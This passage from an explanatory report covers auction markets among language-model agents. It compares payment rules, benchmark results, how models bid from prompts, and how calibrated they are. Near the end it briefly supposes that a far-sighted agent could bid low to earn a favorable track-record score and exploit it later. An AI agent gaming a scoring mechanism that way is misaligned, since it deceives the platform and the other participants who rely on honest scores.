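However, the rivals in this test were very close substitutes. Their costs were at most 50% above or below the base level, so two rivals with a base cost of $0.01 differ by a third of a cent on average. On the best route, the average gap between the top two valuations is therefore less than one cent at every step of a $1.00 task, and truthful CCV bidders pass back nearly everything. Gemp and colleagues reject CCV because it passes back too little when competition is imperfect, but their evidence comes from the case with no competition. The chain test does not show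 how CCV would compare with first-price bidding at gaps like the 8% to 36% that Trivedi and colleagues measured among groups of language models.

The second bidder may also affect the price less than it appears to. In the two-agent calculation above, mirror descent kept the price well below the runner-up's valuation. The translation chain could still work despite this because the reward was many times larger than the cost of the route.

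### News Market: gathering evidence

For the language-model tasks, Gemp and colleagues used only the first-price rule. In two of these tasks, an additional language model, the assessor, reads the task at each step and scores how useful each agent would be from 0 to 10. The bidding network's input is little more than that score. The network keeps one valuation for each score, and the valuation cannot fall as the score rises.

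News Market imitates a service in which agents pay publishers for information. The researchers generated 1,000 fictional business scandals, each with an encyclopedia entry, a technical paper, a news story and a social media post. The agents might be asked for a percentage from an engineering study, given only the social media name of a critic. They then have to find the critic's post, learn the name of the company's chief executive, trace the company through the news and find the study. Because the companies don't exist, a model can't answer from memory.

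Two agents compete to search each kind of source. One writes narrow queries with exact names, and the other writes broad queries meant to fill gaps. A separate sales agent writes the final answer. Each industry has twenty scandals, so broad queries often return documents about the wrong company. The search engine also triples the score of a document that matches an exact identifier. The narrow-query agents therefore produced states that attracted higher bids, and the agents in the market learned this difference from prices.

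The baseline was one model that plans, searches and answers alone. The market's agents all used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small model. Success rates are for the last 100 tasks of training, and costs include running the assessor.

| News Market | Success | Steps per task | Cost per task (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small model | 48.4% | 3.23 | 0.035 |
| One large model (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 78.8% | 4.37 | 1.060 |
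| Market with PPO bidders | 40.0% | 1.85 | 0.053 |
| Market with mirror descent bidders | 73.4% | 3.12 | 0.102 |

With mirror descent, the market closed 82% of the gap between the small model and the large one at about a tenth of the large model's cost. Both the platform and the agents that regularly won work made a profit, so the objection that exact duplicates would earn no profit did not apply to these close rivals.

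With PPO, the market did worse than a single small model. Its chains were also much shorter, at 1.85 steps for questions that need at least three. If agents bid too little for unfinished evidence, the sales agent could win before the evidence was complete, which would produce this pattern.

The assessor did much of the routing, since it was instructed to score the sales agent 0 or 1 until the evidence was complete and to score the publisher with the missing facts 8 or more. It also accounted for almost half of the cost. The researchers' table doesn't include a simpler system that gives each step to the agent with the highest score, so it is hard to isolate the auction's contribution.

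### HotpotQA: the price of the assessor

HotpotQA is a set of questions whose answers combine facts from two paragraphs. Ten agents each hold one paragraph, and two of those paragraphs contain the needed facts. Three other agents compete to answer. An answering agent wins once the evidence is good enough for it to expect the reward, and its payment then goes back to the agents that supplied the facts.

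| HotpotQA | Success | Steps per task | Cost per task (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small model | 84.8% | 2.82 | 0.042 |
| One large model | 91.2% | 2.88 | 1.677 |
| Market with PPO bidders | 58.0% | 1.65 | 0.292 |
| Market with mirror descent bidders | 85.0% | 2.37 | 0.344 |

The market matched the small model's accuracy at eight times its cost. The market's agents cost 0.019 cents per task, which Gemp and colleagues stress is 87 times less than the large model, but the assessor, which has to score thirteen agents at each step, accounted for about 94% of the total cost. The result does show that the market can combine scattered information, because each agent saw only its own paragraph's title, while the small model working alone could see all ten. But an operator who can give one model all the information gains nothing from the auction here.

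### Omni-MATH: when to stop thinking

The third task is the market for competition mathematics problems, in which a submitter ends the work by outbidding the other agents. Three generators first bid to write a solution. Three verifiers then bid against the submitter to check it, and if one wins and finds a fault, three refiners bid against the submitter to correct it. All the agents use Gemini 3.5 Flash, and agents with the same role differ only in their prompts. For example, one verifier solves the problem without seeing the proposed solution, and another looks for the first faulty step.

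| Omni-MATH | Accuracy | Refinements per problem |
|---|---|---|
| First solution, no checking | 69.17% | 0 |
| Always refine once | 70.54% | 1 |
| Always refine twice | 71.80% | 2 |
| One model decides when to refine | 72.59% | 0.24 |
| Auction | 74.83% | 0.28 |

The auction beat every alternative by a statistically significant margin. One of those alternatives, in the fourth row, is a central controller, so this result is the best evidence that bids add something to central control. Refining every solution twice took about seven times as many refinements as the auction and gave lower accuracy, partly because a refiner can spoil a correct answer. The researchers counted only refinements, so the comparison leaves out the market's checking and scoring.

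The bidders in this test used PPO, which did badly on the other two tasks. The chains here were short, with about one refinement for every four problems, so the effect of low bids had few resales over which to build up. That may explain why the results differed, though Gemp and colleagues did not test it.

### Two limits of the comparison

Under the second-price rule and CCV, Gemp and colleagues fixed the shading factor at 1, so their agents learned valuations but not how to bid. This prevented the overbidding that Chang and colleagues saw when second-price bidders were free to learn their bids. The $0.88 top-up is the cost at that step when agents bid their valuations, and it could be higher if they learned how to bid. CCV bidders also could not learn to shade their bids to hold down prices in later auctions.

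The second limit is that all three rules were compared only on the translation chain. The experiments on evidence, questions and mathematics used first-price markets, so it is unknown how CCV or the second-price rule would have performed there. They do show that first-price bidding can work with language models, given enough rivals and a suitable learning method. The learning method can matter a lot even when the payment rule stays the same. On News Market, the results for mirror descent and PPO differed by 33 percentage points. A comparison that used a different learning method for each rule could easily confuse the effect of the method with the effect of the rule.

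### What to log when running a market

The experiments suggest a few records that let an operator find a fault before tasks start to fail. Each record covers one step and one kind of state, because an average across steps can look normal even when one step has only a single buyer.

| What to log | Warning sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Winning bid as a share of the value the winner realised | Falls towards zero under the first-price rule | Single buyer, or rivals that have learned to bid low |
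| | Stays above 1 under any rule | Overbidding or poor estimates |
| Gap between the top two bids | Second bid at or near zero | No real competition at this step |
| Winner's margin | Large at one step, negative just before it | A buyer keeps value that earlier agents need |
| Top-up | Grows while buyers' prices stay flat | Bubble, or a seller bidding on its own output |
| Exits | Several agents leave earlier steps in turn | Too little money flows back from a later step |
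| Task success and number of steps | Both fall together | Agents bid too little for unfinished work |

The platform can calculate the realised value from the winner's reward and resale income, which it knows, and the cost of the work, which it can estimate from the number of tokens the agent used. Single transactions are too noisy, so the platform needs to average the ratio over many sales of similar states. Under the first-price rule, a ratio of 0.7 to 0.9 would be unsurprising, because Trivedi and colleagues found shading of 12% to 29%. A ratio persistently below 1 under the second-price rule or CCV needs another explanation, such as agents waiting for a cheaper task or a ring of buyers.

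Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026), in *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding*, studied repeated second-price auctions between agents that each have a budget or a target return and bid a multiplier times their valuation. They proved that, when profits respond smoothly to bids, an agent whose multiplier fluctuates widely must have high regret, meaning it earns far less than it could have with hindsight. In their simulations with only three bidders, the multipliers of several widely used algorithms cycled, and every agent's regret grew in proportion to the number of auctions.

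They also proved that no efficient bidding method can guarantee low regret for all such agents at once, unless a class of problems that computer scientists believe are hard turns out to be easy. This holds even if a platform coordinates everyone's bids. Their auctions involve no resale, but a platform that runs the bidding software can watch for the same swings without knowing any state's true value.

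Under the first-price rule, the top two bids can make agents look more closely matched than they are. In the mirror descent calculation, the bids were 0.407 and 0.387, while the valuations were 0.90 and 0.70. A platform that owns the agents can read the valuations from their networks, and one that doesn't can compare the value different winners later realised from the same kind of state.

An operator with such valuations can also calculate the welfare guarantee that Trivedi and colleagues derived from the competitive floor. They checked it on 100,000 random subsets of their language models for each range of the guarantee. Among markets with a guarantee of 63% to 64%, the worst one in a thousand reached only 82% of the best possible welfare at an unfavourable equilibrium. Where the guarantee was 90% or more, that figure was 96%. Because these are one-shot auctions, a high guarantee would not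 prove that enough money reaches the start of a chain, but an operator can use a low one to identify the steps that need more bidders.

Margins show who keeps the money and whether owners have a reason to stay. Negative margins usually indicate poor estimates, because an auction tends to select the agent that overestimates a state the most. If two equally good agents misjudge a state worth 0.90 by up to 0.05 either way, the higher estimate averages about 0.917. These errors should shrink with training, so if losses persist, the agent's valuations need a closer look.

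If the top-up on a single sale exceeds the task's reward, somebody must have overbid, by mistake or on purpose. A smaller top-up with a buyer's price of zero may only mean that the step has a single buyer, as with the $0.88 top-up in the translation chain.

Exits need more interpretation because some are healthy. The system improves as unsuccessful agents go bankrupt and successful ones multiply. Qi and colleagues tracked each agent's wealth while their market searched for efficient ways to run a neural network on a chip. In one run, two new agents that inherited their prompts from a successful one failed to earn back their rent and went bankrupt. In another, a different line of agents prospered and multiplied. The platform's charges can also cause exits. When the researchers raised the rent tenfold in their mathematics market, average accuracy fell from 43.9% to 41.8%.

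The order in which agents left helps distinguish these cases. When the translation chain collapsed, agents left because the next buyer paid too little, so the operator should look first at the step after the one that lost its agent. If prices there were normal, the agent was probably worse than its rivals. If they had been falling for some time, any replacement will also go bankrupt until that step has a second buyer.

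## Language models that bid from a prompt: do they respond to the rule?

The bidding networks in the last section needed many auctions to learn. A simpler approach is to give a language model the payment rule and the state's value to it, then ask for a bid. How well this works depends on the model and the wording of the rule. The models also have to estimate what a state is worth to them, and they do this less reliably than they bid.

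### One habit for three payment rules

*Engineering Simplicity*, a study by Zhu, Shah and Parkes, tested four models that had not been trained to bid. In each second-price auction, three bidders received private values drawn at random between $0 and $49, read the rules, wrote a short plan and submitted a bid. The study then repeated the test with an ascending clock auction, in which the price rises by $0.50 at a time and each bidder chooses whether to stay or leave. A truthful bidder would score zero in both columns.

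| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed bid | Average bid minus value, clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

All four models underbid on average, while people in laboratory versions of this auction tend to overbid. The models' most common plan was one suited to a first-price auction. GPT-4o, for example, wrote "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win."

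GPT-4o also bid in first-price and third-price auctions, and its bids barely changed with the rule. The table compares its bids with the equilibrium bids for three bidders with uniformly distributed values.

| The winner pays | Equilibrium bid, as a share of value | GPT-4o's average bid |
|---|---|---|
| its own bid | 67% | 82% |
| the second-highest bid | 100% | 88% |
| the third-highest bid | 200% | 88% |

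In a chain, this habit would help sellers under the first-price rule and hurt them under the second-price rule. If five winners in a row bid these shares of their valuations and the work were free, the first bid under the first-price rule would be 37% of the final reward, compared with 13% in equilibrium. Under the second-price rule, it would be 53%, compared with 100% in equilibrium.

When models underbid by different amounts, the auction can also give work to an agent that values it less. On these averages, a Gemma agent that values a state at $30 would bid about $24.70 and lose to a Claude agent that values it at $26 and bids $25.50.

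### The same auctions with people

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; last revised September 2026) compared five models with people. Published experiments rarely include individual bids, so the researchers reconstructed the human bids from summary statistics. The table shows the average distance between bids and the theoretical bid, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid.

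| Bidder | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% |

People and the three large models without extended reasoning did worse in the first-price auction. The researchers ranked five auction formats by the size of the errors, and GPT-4o's ranking agreed with the human one on eight of the ten pairs of formats, a rank correlation of 0.60. The small Llama model reversed the human ranking of the three formats it completed.

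A designer could therefore use these models to guess which of two rules will cause more mistakes, but not how large the mistakes will be or whether they will be overbids or underbids. In the second-price auction, 81% of GPT-4o's clear errors were underbids, while about 92% of people's were overbids.

The best evidence that a prompted model can respond to the payment rule comes from GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers. It bid almost exactly two thirds of its value under the first-price rule and almost exactly its full value under the second-price rule.

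### Newer models and a reworded rule

An appendix to *Engineering Simplicity* repeats the second-price test with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their average error was only $0.03. In 55% of GPT-5's plans and 43% of Claude Sonnet 5's, the main content was a formal argument that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy.

Some models made larger errors when the researchers described the same auction without the words "second-highest bid". In this version, each bidder faced a "price to win" equal to the highest bid placed by any other player, and paid that price if its own bid was higher. Claude Sonnet 5 had bid exactly its value under the usual description, but its average error rose to $8.70. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, and the two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

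Claude Sonnet 5's error appears in 145 of its plans, where it correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction and then bid about two thirds of its value. At the average value of $24.50, that bid is about $8 too low.

A platform for agents is likely to write its own description of its payment rule, and it could easily describe second-price payment or CCV in unusual words. It can test the description with little effort by giving each model that exact text and random values, then comparing the bids with the values. It needs to repeat the test whenever the wording or the model changes.

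### Explaining why truth is safe

The researchers also tried adding text to the standard rules for the four older models. The table shows the average distance between bid and value, whether the bid was above or below.

| Added or changed text | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Sets out what happens if the bid wins and if it loses | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| States that the bid decides whether the bidder wins, not what it pays | $3.20 | $1.95 |
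| Asks for the worst case of each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Restates the payment as a "price to win" | $3.20 | $3.55 |
| Asks what the other bidders will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Tells the model to be averse to risk | $3.20 | $4.71 |

Both texts that improved bidding explain that a bid does not set the price. Asking the model to think about its rivals made bidding worse, because under a truthful rule the best bid does not depend on what rivals do. Each of the two improvements is statistically significant when tested alone but falls just short of significance after correction for all twenty texts tried.

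The models' written plans did not reliably show whether an explanation had improved their bids. Bids improved after the explanation about winning and paying, but none of the 600 plans repeated its point. After the explanation about worst cases, 43% of plans discussed worst cases, but bids hardly changed. A platform should therefore judge an explanation by the bids.

### Using a clock

The clock auction helped the older models more than most text added to the prompt did. In a sealed-bid auction, a bidder must compare its options against each possible rival bid to confirm that bidding its true value is safe.

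In a clock auction, the bidder faces a simpler choice. If a state is worth 0.90 to the bidder and the price is 0.60, leaving earns nothing, and staying can't lose money as long as the bidder leaves by the time the price reaches 0.90. Economists call a rule obviously strategy-proof when, at every decision, the worst result of the truthful choice is at least as good as the best result of departing from it.

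This may not be the whole explanation. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) discusses an experiment in which people submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock determine the outcome. Watching the clock removed about half of the difference in errors between sealed-bid and full clock auctions, although bidders had the same choices as in an ordinary sealed-bid auction. The paper attributes this improvement to learning from the environment.

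In a sequential market, a clock auction suits CCV better than the second-price rule. The clock stops when the runner-up leaves, so the platform learns what the runner-up would pay but not how much higher the winner would have gone. CCV needs only the runner-up's price, but the second-price rule also needs the winner's full bid, because the seller should receive that amount.

A clock auction also needs many model calls. With price steps of 0.01, each serious bidder makes about 90 decisions for a state worth 0.90, compared with one for a sealed bid. GPT-5-mini never completed the clock auction in Shah and colleagues' runs, because it stated the dominant strategy instead of answering at each price.

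A clock auction adds overhead for little gain when the model already bids truthfully in sealed auctions. If the owner already has a valuation, ordinary code can submit it as the bid under either truthful rule.

### First-price bidding with the odds supplied

First-price bidders also have to decide how far below their value to bid. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six small open reasoning models do this. Each model received its value and a menu of five or seven bids, with the estimated chance of winning at each. It had to pick the bid with the highest expected profit, which a calculator can do exactly.

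With reasoning cut off at 768 tokens, the models closed between 42% and 85% of the gap between answering without reasoning and using the calculator. Five of the six rarely made arithmetic mistakes. More often, a model wrote down the best option's value and then chose another bid, and its wrong answers tended towards the highest bid on the menu. On auctions built from eBay prices, wrong answers cost bidders 7% to 17% of the profit that the calculator's bids would have earned.

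Allowing up to 4,096 tokens closed 91% to 100% of the gap for the five models tested that way. For four of them, the reasoning cost between 0.45 and 1.11 cents per decision, though batching requests would lower this. An entire task in Gemp and colleagues' news research market cost about 0.1 cents. Long reasoning before every bid makes sense only when each sale is worth much more than the reasoning costs.

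A simpler safeguard worked nearly as well. Khaleti and colleagues used a program to compare the model's final bid with the figures in its reasoning, and substituted the calculator's bid where the two disagreed. The 768-token models then closed 84% to 100% of the gap on the eBay auctions.

### Agents that misjudge their own chances

In all of these tests, the researchers told the bidder its value. An agent in a real market has to estimate it from its chance of success, its costs and the resale price. *MarketBench* tested the first two estimates by asking six models to predict their chance of success and token use before attempting each of 93 software repair tasks.

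| Model | Average stated chance of success | Tasks solved | Tokens forecast | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

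The models differed widely in confidence despite having nearly equal ability. Only the two Claude models forecast success on individual tasks better than a constant guess equal to the average success rate. Every model underestimated its token use, Gemini by a factor of 31.

The researchers then simulated a procurement auction, in which an agent asks for a price and receives payment only if it succeeds. A failure costs it $2. With token cost $c$ and estimated chance of success $p$, the lowest price at which the agent breaks even is

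$$b^*=\frac{c+2(1-p)}{p}$$

Each model faced a random price limit between $0 and $1 and won if its asking price was below the limit. Excluding token costs, the asking price calculated from average confidence is about $0.15 for Gemini and $1.16 for GPT-5.2, which is above any possible limit. The two models solved the same share of tasks, so both should have asked for about $0.48. Gemini won 85% of the auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5%.

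Underconfidence cost the bidder more here. GPT-5.2 earned $0.006 per task, but would have earned $0.385 if it had known exactly which tasks it could solve. Gemini earned $0.303 out of a possible $0.391.

On harder tasks, the models were all overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 difficult software tasks. A model read a finished patch, written by an agent running on the same model, and estimated the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of its patches worked. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77% against 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5's 61% against 27%.

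This test resembles what a downstream agent does when it inspects a state before buying it. Given one successful and one failed patch, the models rated the successful one higher between 51% and 58% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. If bids depended only on these judgments, good work would sell for hardly more than bad work, and upstream agents would have little reason to produce it.

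### Why a truthful rule rewards overconfidence

A truthful rule makes an agent bid its own estimate of a state's value, even if the estimate is wrong. Suppose finishing a task pays 1.00 and costs 0.02. Agent A succeeds 60% of the time but estimates 93%, so it bids 0.91 for a state worth 0.58 to it. Agent B succeeds 80% of the time but estimates 63%, so it bids 0.61 for a state worth 0.78 to it. A wins, and welfare is 0.58 instead of 0.78.

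Under the second-price rule and CCV, A pays 0.61 and loses 0.03 per task on average. If B's bid were 0.50, A would earn 0.08 per task and stay in the market indefinitely. Under the first-price rule with both agents shading by 10%, A would pay 0.82 and lose 0.24 per task, so its money would run out about eight times as fast.

Under the second-price rule, the seller receives A's full 0.91, with the platform contributing 0.30 of it, so an honest mistake inflates prices upstream just as a deliberate overbid does. Under CCV, the seller receives 0.61.

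### Showing models their record

The simplest remedy is to tell each model how it has done before. *MarketBench* gave each model a short summary of its success rate, past confidence and typical token use on the other tasks. Average stated confidence rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual success rate of 79.0%, and the average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.107 to 0.062.

Average profit in the simulated auctions fell only slightly, from $0.085 to $0.082 per task, and the shortfall from perfect knowledge fell from $0.24 to $0.23. A record corrects a model's average confidence, but bidding well also requires predicting which particular tasks the model will fail.

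The six models also bid on 50 of the tasks in a live system. An operator gave each task to the bidder with the best score, which was based on its stated confidence, price and expected cost. A different model could make a second attempt.

| Who chose the worker | Tasks solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Bids, first run | 29 |
| Bids, second run | 23 |
| Bids, with each model shown its record | 28 |
| GPT-5.2-pro as central planner | 27 |
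| Nobody: GPT-5.2 did every task | 24 |

Two runs with the same set-up differed by six tasks, as large as any other difference in the table, so the results can't show whether bidding beats a planner or whether the record helped. The operator also paid the running costs itself, so the runs do not compare payment rules.

### Learning values from outcomes

A platform can correct bidders' confidence itself instead of leaving this to them. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) auctions the parts of a task to the model with the highest confidence after a deduction for cost. With uncorrected confidence, the auction did worse than the stronger model alone on four of five benchmarks, by up to 4 percentage points.

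They then used public test questions with known answers to measure how often each level of confidence was justified on each kind of task. With this correction, the auction beat the stronger model on all five benchmarks, by 0.2 to 8.7 points. Part of the gain came from planning. On one benchmark, splitting questions into steps added 1.9 points and the auction added another 1.9. The smallest gain was on scientific programming, where the correction was based on competitive programming questions instead.

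Training can also improve the estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded an agent at each step according to how well its stated confidence matched the final outcome. The average calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and task success did not fall. From its first step, the agent could recognise tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a market, this ability to recognise likely failures would help an agent choose which tasks to bid on more than it would help a buyer judge half-finished work.

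*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found only a weak to moderate correlation between coding agents' forecasts of their own token use and their actual use. An owner can instead estimate a task's cost from the average cost of past tasks of the same kind. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) showed that a cheap trial run can also predict the cost of a new coding task.

The trained networks of Gemp and colleagues learn valuations from the agent's actual earnings instead of its self-assessment. This takes data, since an observed success rate of 80% has a standard error of 9 percentage points after 20 attempts and 4 points after 100. New agents and rare kinds of task will need another source of estimates, such as test tasks with known answers.

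### Scoring bidders by track record

In an open market, the platform can't retrain other owners' agents, but it can adjust their bids. *MarketBench* suggests using a quality score based on how well an agent's past claims matched its results, much as advertising auctions combine bids with predicted relevance.

Suppose the platform multiplies each bid by the agent's past ratio of realised value to bid. In the example with overconfident agent A, the ratio is 0.58/0.91 = 0.64 for A and 0.78/0.61 = 1.28 for B. The corrected bids are 0.58 and 0.78, so B wins. The platform then charges B the lowest bid that would still have won, 0.58/1.28 = 0.45. B's bid doesn't affect this price, so a short-sighted agent still does best to bid its estimate.

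An agent that plans ahead could bid low to earn a favorable ratio and use it later on valuable tasks. Newcomers need some guaranteed trials before they have a score. The score is harder to interpret under the first-price rule, because a low bid may come from either shading or an underestimate.
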